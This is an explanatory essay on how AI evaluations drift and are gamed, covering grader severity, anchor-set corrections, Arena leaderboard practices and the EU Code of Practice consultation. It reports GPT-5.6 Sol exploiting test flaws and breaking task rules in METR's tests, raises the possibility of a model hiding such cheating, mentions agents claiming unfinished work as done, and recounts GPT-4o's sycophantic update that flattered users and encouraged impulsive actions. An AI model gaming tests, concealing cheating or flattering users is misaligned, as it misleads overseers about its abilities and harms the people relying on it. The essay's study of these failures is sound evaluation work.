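| Clinical AI outputs, experiments 5 to 7 | Median tau | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

The first row comes from *JHealthBench-L* (2026), the Japanese version. It also reports that two physicians' total scores for the same answers differed by an average of 23.5 points out of 100. An automatic grader can agree with physicians as closely as they agree with each other and still give many answers the wrong score.

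The last two rows come from *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), in which clinicians and an AI model each wrote marking criteria for the same cases. The AI criteria overtook the clinicians' partly because the clinicians agreed less with one another in the later experiments, so the standard "as good as human agreement" can change from one experiment to the next.

An automatic grader's measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. In *ClinConsensus*, the same grader scored an F1 of 0.779 against one group of physicians and 0.738 against another. Agreement between AI graders is even weaker evidence that they grade accurately. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the criteria without using human judgements made AI graders agree more with one another, but not more with people.

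Fatigue doesn't affect an automatic grader, and its developers can keep the same version for years. But replacing that version has the same effect as replacing every human grader on one day. GDPval's grader, which used GPT-5, also matched human experts less well on the work of OpenAI's own strong models, in line with earlier evidence that models favour their own output. Even an unchanged model can grade the same answer differently, so *JHealthBench-L* had each candidate model grade the answers three times and rejected any whose decisions agreed less than 90 per cent of the time.

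### Scores in late 2026

The original HealthBench has become less useful for comparing the best models. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that selects medical tests for AI, ran eight models on it and dropped it in November because the scores barely distinguished them. The project kept HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026. This newer benchmark has 525 cases based on questions that clinicians ask AI models, and its scoring adjusts for answer length. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians reviewed every case.

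Vellum, a software company, lists GPT-6 Astra at 63.4 on HealthBench Professional, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 60.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5. These figures predate OpenAI's 22 September correction to its HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had run the earlier evaluations with a wrong setting, and it revised the results without any change to the model or the physicians' criteria.

Average scores also hide large differences. Among the ten leading models in the *InclusionMed* index, the median score on HealthBench Professional was 69.1 for communicating with patients but 47.0 for medical calculations. Scores for safety and ethics ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. A developer could raise its model's average by improving how it communicates with patients, without improving its medical calculations.

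In the first GDPval results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* now uses the same tasks to compare models with one another, rating them on an Elo scale, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so there is no clear leader.

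The testing company fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 266 points means graders would prefer Opus 5.5's work about 82 per cent of the time. But an employer can't learn from this how often Opus 5.5 beats a professional. Setting one model's rating also doesn't keep the graders' standards constant. If they begin to value presentation more, every other model's rating can move while DeepSeek's stays at 1600.

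### Why standards move

Fatigue is the simplest cause of shifting standards. Guangming Ling, Pamela Mollaun and Xiaoming Xi (2014) studied people who score spoken English tests and found that shorter shifts generally produced better scoring. A GDPval grader who spends more than an hour on each comparison may face the same problem. Random order helps because fatigue then affects all the models about equally.

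Individual graders can also become harsher or more lenient, even within days. In *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (2000), Peter Congdon and Joy McQueen followed 16 people marking the writing of 8,285 schoolchildren over seven days. The markers had trained together, yet ten were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first.

A constant difference between two graders is easier to deal with. In *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models explain hospital discharge instructions, one physician gave top marks for clarity in 42 of 45 conversations, while another scored about a point lower throughout. Their ratings matched exactly only about half the time but were rarely more than a point apart. This difference cancels out if both physicians grade every model, but it looks like a change in quality if one grades the old model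 and the other grades the new one.

Rising expectations are harder to detect because graders may feel that they are applying the same standard. David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a series of blue and purple dots and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to call some purple dots blue, even when they were asked and paid to be consistent. Their judgments shifted in the same way when they looked for unethical research proposals. The participants weren't professional graders, but if graders behave similarly, they will penalize smaller faults as bad answers become rare, and scores could stay flat while models improve.

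Criteria can also change because graders learn from the answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine professionals who build products with language models as they judged how well a model had picked out names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns.

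Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". They compare it to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read more of the class's work, and doubt that longer sessions would have settled the criteria. The study was small, but it shows why drift isn't always carelessness. One participant sometimes gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades, which made the grades more comparable but less accurate.

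HealthBench avoids some of this by keeping the physicians' criteria fixed. But this means a model gets no credit for a useful point that nobody thought of in 2025 and no penalty for a new kind of mistake. Whoever runs such a test can update the criteria, but then has to regrade some old answers to find out how much of the next change in scores comes from the update.

### How exam boards detect and correct drift

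Exam boards need thousands of markers to apply the same standard, and they check them while they work. In England, where most examiners mark on screen, senior examiners agree the marks for some answers in advance, and the exam board mixes these "seeds" into each examiner's work without identifying them. An examiner whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones has to stop marking, and other examiners can re-mark the affected papers.

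Seeds catch unusual examiners, but they don't eliminate disagreement between examiners in subjective subjects. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, estimated in 2018 that mathematics candidates had about a 96 per cent chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given them. In combined English language and literature, the chance was only 52 per cent.

Comparing marks between years requires an anchor set of old answers that are marked again. The answers have not changed, so any consistent change in their marks must come from the marking. TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, gives current markers some pupils' answers from the previous round. America's national school assessment does the same and can retrain its markers if their scores differ too much from the earlier ones.

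Exam researchers also use rater models, which estimate each marker's severity along with the quality of the work. One of the best known is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre set out in 1989. For a criterion that an answer either meets or fails, it is

log-odds of a pass = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the grader.

If an answer has a quality of 1.5 and a criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, a grader of average severity, 0, has log-odds of 1 of passing the answer, and so passes it 73 per cent of the time. A stricter grader, with a severity of 1, has log-odds of 0 and passes it half the time. Researchers can estimate these severities only if enough graders mark the same answers, or are linked through other graders who share answers with them. If each physician marks a separate batch, researchers cannot tell a harsh physician from a batch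 of bad answers.

The formula also shows why a rater model needs anchors. If every grader's severity falls by 1, the chance of a pass is exactly the same as if every answer's quality had risen by 1, so data from one round can't distinguish the two. Regrading old answers can, because their quality hasn't changed. Given Congdon and McQueen's result, one severity estimate per grader isn't enough for a long marking period, so exam boards need to spread anchors throughout it.

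### A worked correction

Suppose that model A scored 62 last year and model B scores 68 now, on the same questions. The laboratory also had this year's graders mark 40 of last year's answers again, mixed in with the new ones. These anchor answers averaged 60 last year and 65 this year. The correction is

drift = 65 − 60 = 5

real gain = (68 − 62) − 5 = 1.

Five of the six points therefore came from more generous marking. Half of the graders had also worked on last year's test, and they gave the anchors 2 points more than before. The new half gave them 8 points more, so the average drift was 5 points. A change in the returning graders' standards accounts for 2 of those points. The other 3 arose because the laboratory replaced half the pool with people who were 6 points more generous than those who stayed.

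The correction works only if the same mix of graders marks the anchors and model B's answers. Suppose the laboratory split the anchors equally between the two groups but not the new answers:

| Who marked model B | Drift in model B's score | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Half returning, half new graders | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% returning, 20% new | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 20% returning, 80% new | 6.8 | −0.8 |

Model B could be nearly 3 points better than model A or slightly worse, and the published scores would be the same. The laboratory can avoid this by assigning answers to graders at random or by correcting each group's scores separately.

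Forty anchors are also too few to establish that model B is better. Their scores rose by 5 points on average, but the changes had a standard deviation of 12 points, so the standard error of the average change is 12/√40, or 1.9 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the real gain runs from about −2.7 to 4.7, even before allowing for uncertainty in the scores of 62 and 68. The laboratory would need 576 anchors to reduce the standard error to 0.5, which would put a gain of 1 two standard errors from zero.

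A more direct method is to have the current graders mark both models' answers to the same questions, without telling them which is which. Any general change in severity then affects A and B alike. This roughly doubles the cost of grading, but that is a small expense compared with releasing the wrong model. It only works if the laboratory has kept model A's answers, since it may no longer be able to run that model.

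Anchor sets also become less useful over time. Graders may recognise old answers, and their grades for weak models' answers are poor evidence of how they treat excellent ones. The laboratory can replace part of the set each year, but every new link adds uncertainty. After four yearly links like this one, the standard error would be about 3.8 points. An anchor set should therefore include some very good answers from the start and change slowly.

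### METR's treatment of cheating

A single scoring rule can matter more than all the graders' habits. In its June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to decide what to do when the model solved a task by exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking the task's rules. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on that decision:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
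|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure measures how long a task the model can complete as instructed. Counting it as success comes closer to measuring what the model can achieve when it ignores instructions, though exploiting a test may be easier than doing the work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR published all three figures but considered none of them a robust measure of Sol's abilities.

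Keeping the usual rule makes models easier to compare, but only if METR detects cheating equally well each time. If a model hid its cheating better, more of it would be counted as success, and the model's time horizon would rise even if its abilities hadn't improved. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. METR could use an anchor set here too, by keeping disputed attempts from older models and asking current reviewers to classify them again without seeing the earlier decisions.

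### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Unlike organisers of grading panels, organisers of forecasting panels want to measure changes in the experts' opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for example, includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting events. If the panel's average forecast rises, members may have changed their minds, or sceptics may have left and enthusiasts joined.

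The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first survey, in the summer of 2025, and the eighth, in April and May 2026, so newcomers cannot have caused any change in the averages. Participants predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

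The changes were modest, with about 74 per cent of participants staying within one level of their first forecast, 15 per cent raising it by more than one level and 11 per cent lowering it by more than one. People who keep answering surveys about AI may differ from those who stop, so the result for the 264 may not apply to everyone who joined in 2025. A participant who gives a higher number may have changed their view of AI or of what the levels mean. The institute could check which by asking members to place the same technology, such as the smartphone, on the scale in every survey.

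The panelists also forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a system to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It uses professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise as people get better at their jobs with AI's help. The median expert thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, expects it in 2050. Many of today's members will have left by then, so their forecasts depend partly on whom the institute recruits to replace them.

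## Public votes, user ratings and written comments

Members of the public also judge AI systems, by voting on answers, rating a product they use or commenting on proposed rules. They raise questions and report experiences that experts may have missed. But companies can learn to please voters, and well-staffed organisations can dominate a consultation.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena uses the votes to give each model a rating, R, on an Elo scale. The chance that model A beats model B is

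P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Only the gap between the ratings matters. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and 10 to that power is 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64 per cent, of the votes. With a 10-point lead, it should win just over 51 per cent.

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to find the ratings that best explain the votes. This method can compare two AI models that have never been matched against each other. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it rates A above C. This works only if the published votes are a fair sample of each model's results, common opponents link all the models, and the questions stay broadly similar over time.

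New questions arrive every day, so developers can't memorise the test. Voters can also reward a useful point that nobody listed in advance, which HealthBench's fixed criteria can't do.

### The best of 27 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested many versions of an unreleased model on Arena under false names, then published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Google tested ten in early 2025. The study found no academic laboratory doing this.

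Choosing the best score afterwards inflates it, even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is the model's true rating plus a random error, because a different set of visitors would have voted differently. The highest of 27 such scores probably belongs to a variant that happened to get favourable voters. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that score will on average be two standard deviations too high.

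The size of a standard deviation depends on the number of votes. Against opponents of similar strength, and ignoring ties, it is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000. The average inflation is then:

| Equally good variants tested | Error in the best score | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 standard deviations | 6 points | 4 points |
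| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 standard deviations | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.2 standard deviations | 25 points | 14 points |

A 22-point advantage corresponds to winning only 53 per cent of votes, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

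Arena replied that the copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. Arena was right, but a company can benefit from that noise by seeing several scores before choosing one. Arena had a stronger objection to the paper's simulation. The paper gave the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The result depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

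If the variants really differ, part of the gain is real, because the company has found the version that Arena's visitors like best. Arena thinks it is good to help developers do this. It is less helpful to readers who take the ranking as a measure of general quality, or to a rival that submitted one model without knowing it could test 27.

The Llama 4 model that Meta entered on the public leaderboard was also customised to appeal to human voters, and differed from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that "Meta should have made it clearer" what it had submitted. Arena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its rules.

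### Unequal access to the questions

Companies also learn from the questions that visitors ask. When a company runs its own model for Arena, every question put to that model passes through the company's servers. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2 per cent of all Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent. A single model from one of these companies took part in up to 34 per cent of a day's contests, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3 per cent.

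To test whether such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, taking none, 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the training examples from Arena. They compared the copies with one of Meta's models on 500 difficult Arena questions. The copies' win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 per cent. Scores on a general knowledge test did not improve, so the copies had probably learned mainly the style of question.

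Arena objected that an AI judge, rather than human voters, had picked the winners. Singh and colleagues chose this test because its rankings closely match Arena's, but the match could be weaker for a model trained on similar questions. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data can help, but not how much it would raise a model's public rating.

Retiring old models can distort the ranking too. The researchers counted 205 of 243 models that had almost stopped appearing in contests, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of questions in English fell from over 80 per cent to nearly half. A retired model that is good at Russian gets no credit when more visitors ask questions in Russian. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others.

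Eight of the paper's 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and competes with the companies the paper describes as favoured. They disclosed this and explained that their experience as entrants had led to the study. Arena said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any provider test several variants, and that Cohere had tested nine models before release in 2025. A policy open to every provider can still favour the companies that know about it and have many variants to test.

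The two sides ended up close together on one disputed figure, the open models' share. Arena complained that the researchers had left many open models out of their count, and Arena put the share at 40.9 per cent. The revised paper's figures add up to 38.6 per cent.

### Arena's new rules

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena did neither, and under the 30 April 2026 version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it still allows several private variants, subject to capacity, and reports their results only to the provider.

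Other changes partly addressed the criticism. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods. If it tested a model anonymously, it marks the model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. In 2025, when the project was called LMArena, its policy applied a similar label only if a provider tested more than ten variants at once, but it set the threshold at 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers more models but has no stated threshold.

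New votes reduce the error but don't remove it. If Arena combines 1,000 private votes with 2,000 new ones, the 22-point inflation for the best of 27 variants falls to about 7. Counting only the new votes would eliminate it. Arena has already left out older votes for other reasons. In July 2026, for example, it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes cast since the start of that month. Arena could also print the number of private variants beside each score, which would reveal no other commercial secret.

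Arena also corrects for voters' habits. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena estimated both effects and subtracted them from the ratings, much as exam researchers allow for a harsh marker.

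### From research project to company

Arena became a company in April 2025, the month the paper appeared. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* reports that Arena earned nothing in its first two and a half years. In September 2025 it began selling AI developers detailed analyses of their models' performance, priced by the number of contests. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that sales of these evaluations had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. The voters are unpaid, but they can use the models for free.

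Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, nearly double its January valuation. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) lists among them the investment arm of Salesforce, which builds its own AI models. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena, when announcing the funding, said the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that it was beginning to fill this role.

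Arena's customers include the companies it ranks, the same conflict of interest that credit rating agencies had before 2008. Arena is better protected than they were, because it publishes its ranking code and some of its data, and no analyst decides a model's score. But it chooses which models appear more often, when to retire models and which votes to count, and bias in these choices would be harder to notice than a falsified score.

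Arena's newer rankings depend more on such choices. Since June 2026 it has also ranked AI agents by what happens while they work, such as whether a user has to correct them. On 8 October it added an Alignment Index, which counts unauthorised actions, false attributions and claims to have finished work that the agent has not done. Somebody has to define an unauthorised action, which is closer to an expert's task than to a public vote. OpenAI's models did best in the first results, and Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. On 12 October Arena changed how it measures agents' mistakes with computer commands, and many models moved up or down. It explained the change and promised to recalculate earlier scores, so that users could tell whether a score had changed because of the new definition or because the model was better.

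### ChatGPT's flattering update

A company can train a model directly on what users like. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

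OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the decision to release a model that flattered users. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Automated tests of the finished model looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

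OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It chose to rely on good figures over the testers' vague warning, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

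The trial was a weaker check than it looked because it partly repeated the training, which had rewarded the model for answers that users liked. OpenAI then counted users' approval as evidence that the model was good. Adding participants would have made the measure of approval more precise, but would not have revealed the harm. A user who gets a flattering answer about a business plan may learn only months later that the plan was bad.

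User feedback also helped to expose the mistake. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the release and concluded by the Sunday that something was wrong. Users could discuss a pattern across many conversations, which a thumbs-up on a single answer cannot record.

OpenAI announced several changes to how it weighs expert testers:

- Testers' judgements count for more in the decision to release a model.
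- Concerns about behaviour, including deception and personality, can block a release even if they are hard to measure and the user trial looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who have agreed to give direct feedback.

OpenAI didn't say how many testers must object, who settles disagreements or whether it will publish the objections. It also didn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they object to half of all models, their warning about this one is weaker evidence of a problem. OpenAI could find out by having testers write down their concerns, and how serious they consider them, before they see the results of the user trial. After a year it could compare those notes with what went wrong. This would make the testers better informed critics, but they would still not be independent,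 because they work for OpenAI.

### The consultation on the EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act sets only broad duties for providers of general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them, and a company that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the law. The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to write the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) required them to have no interest that could affect their impartiality and to declare any related interests. They were unpaid, and their main task was to turn other people's comments into a text.

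Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024, and the European Commission later counted more than 1,400. They included AI companies, campaign groups, publishers and academics. Over three rounds, they could comment at online meetings or in writing within two weeks. The Commission reports more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. If the submissions were spread evenly, each round brought more than 500. If the chairs and vice-chairs divided these equally, each would have read about 41 per round, and no one would have read them all.

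As the Code's "main addressees", providers could also attend separate workshops with the chairs in every round. The AI Office announced this at the start and promised to make the discussions transparent, for example by sharing minutes with all participants.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, argued that this gave providers a structural advantage. Fifteen American companies, almost half the total, were on the reported list for the workshops. Sources told the investigators that the other participants never received the minutes. In the general meetings, most people had to submit questions beforehand and vote for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves or type comments. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them then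 that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the charge. A spokesman quoted in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's call, which reserved one channel for providers. The Commission could have argued more convincingly that providers have to carry out the rules and know which ones are technically impossible, so a separate discussion with them was reasonable as long as others could see and answer what they said.

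The complaint about the last weeks is more serious. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that a few American companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and were the only ones to have seen the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official. More workshops for campaign groups would not have solved this, because people cannot comment on a draft they have not seen. Unlike other participants, the companies could also threaten not to sign the Code, which is voluntary and which the Commission wanted well-known companies to sign. Meta announced in February, months before the text was final, that it would not sign.

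### Did the companies change the Code?

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft argued, in identical words, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should not be on the list of risks every provider of the most powerful models must assess. The third draft moved this risk to a list for possible consideration. The same draft replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about those datasets.

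The sequence fits the investigators' explanation but doesn't prove it. The chairs may have decided that discrimination did not meet the Act's definition of a systemic risk, which concerns the most capable models. Carpenter and Moss would also ask whether the change went against the public interest. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes more modestly that industry participation shaped the Code "to a significant extent".

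On the day the final version came out, the industry association CCIA Europe also complained, in *AI Act* (2025), that it still placed a "disproportionate burden" on providers. An industry association has a reason to say this about almost any rule, and companies can dislike the result even after winning important concessions. Complaints from both sides therefore don't show that the chairs found a fair balance. A published explanation of each change would be better evidence.

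The chairs also relied on contractors with ties to the companies. The Commission hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting. Wavestone helped French firms adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Intellera belonged to Accenture, and CEPS had large technology companies among its paying members. In June, Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had prepared a complaint about the consultancies to the European Ombudsman. An expert on conflicts of interest told the investigators that such ties are not automatically conflicts. Organising meetings gives the contractors little influence, but sources said they also reviewed or summarised written comments, and a summary can unintentionally weaken an argument.

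Later it became unclear who was responsible for correcting the Code. A member of the European Parliament complained that it seemed to excuse some providers from the Act's duty to record their models' energy use. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission had replied that it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked for a meeting by 20 March 2026. If the Commission is right, participants whose comments the chairs ignored have nobody to ask for a decision on those points.

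### What each group can judge

The three kinds of participant know different things:

| | Arena's voters | ChatGPT users | Participants in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Volunteers, many of them developers | Customers who click a rating or join a trial | Organisations and experts with time to read drafts |
| What they judge well | Which of two answers they prefer | Whether an answer was pleasant or useful at the time | Whether a rule is workable, or leaves out a harm |
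| What they easily miss | Errors outside their own knowledge | Harm that appears later | Costs and risks that only companies can measure |
| How others can exploit it | Testing many variants, or training on the questions | Training a model to please | Sending more staff, or threatening not to sign |

None of these groups represents the public as a whole. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Adding more volunteers of the same kind wouldn't correct that. A random sample of citizens would be more representative, but most of them could not check an answer about tax law or judge a rule on cyber-security. An expert panel could ask citizens which mistakes matter most to them, and ask tax lawyers whether the answer is right.

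### Answering comments fairly

A panel can reduce the advantage of the best-organised side by counting arguments rather than submissions. The same paragraph from Google and Microsoft would count as one argument, as would the same letter from a thousand supporters of a campaign. The panel should then publish one reply to each distinct argument, with a reason for accepting or rejecting it. This also limits the overload that Wagner found in environmental rule-making, because an extra hundred pages get no more attention unless they contain something new.

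A group of experts advising California on advanced AI published a draft report in March 2025 and received over 60 submissions, with companies, academics and campaign groups each sending at least a quarter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises the comments and explains how the group responded. To protect privacy, it doesn't attribute individual comments, so readers can't tell which side obtained a particular change. For a code that decides how companies comply with the law, organisations' comments should be published under their names, with exceptions for individuals and genuine trade secrets.

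The chairs of the EU's Code could have published a table with each draft, listing every important change, who had asked for it and why the chairs agreed. Outsiders could then have seen whether the softer rule on discrimination followed from a legal argument or only from a lobbying paper. They could also have counted how often each side succeeded. The count would help them decide where to look for capture, but it would not prove it, because one side may have had better arguments.

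When a provider comments that a safety test would cost too much, only the provider may have the figures. The panel could ask for them, have an expert without ties to the company check them, and publish a summary. Without figures, it should treat the claim as an opinion. Campaign groups that predict a harm should likewise say who would suffer it and how, though the panel can't expect them to have a company's data.

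Everyone should receive each draft on the same day, including the last one before publication. If private talks with a company lead to a substantial change, the panel can reopen that passage to comments for a week. Small organisations need longer deadlines or payment for their time, since they may have only one or two people following the whole process, whereas a large company has a policy department. Thirteen unpaid experts can't do all this work alone, so they need staff to sort the comments. Those staff should have no clients among the commenters.
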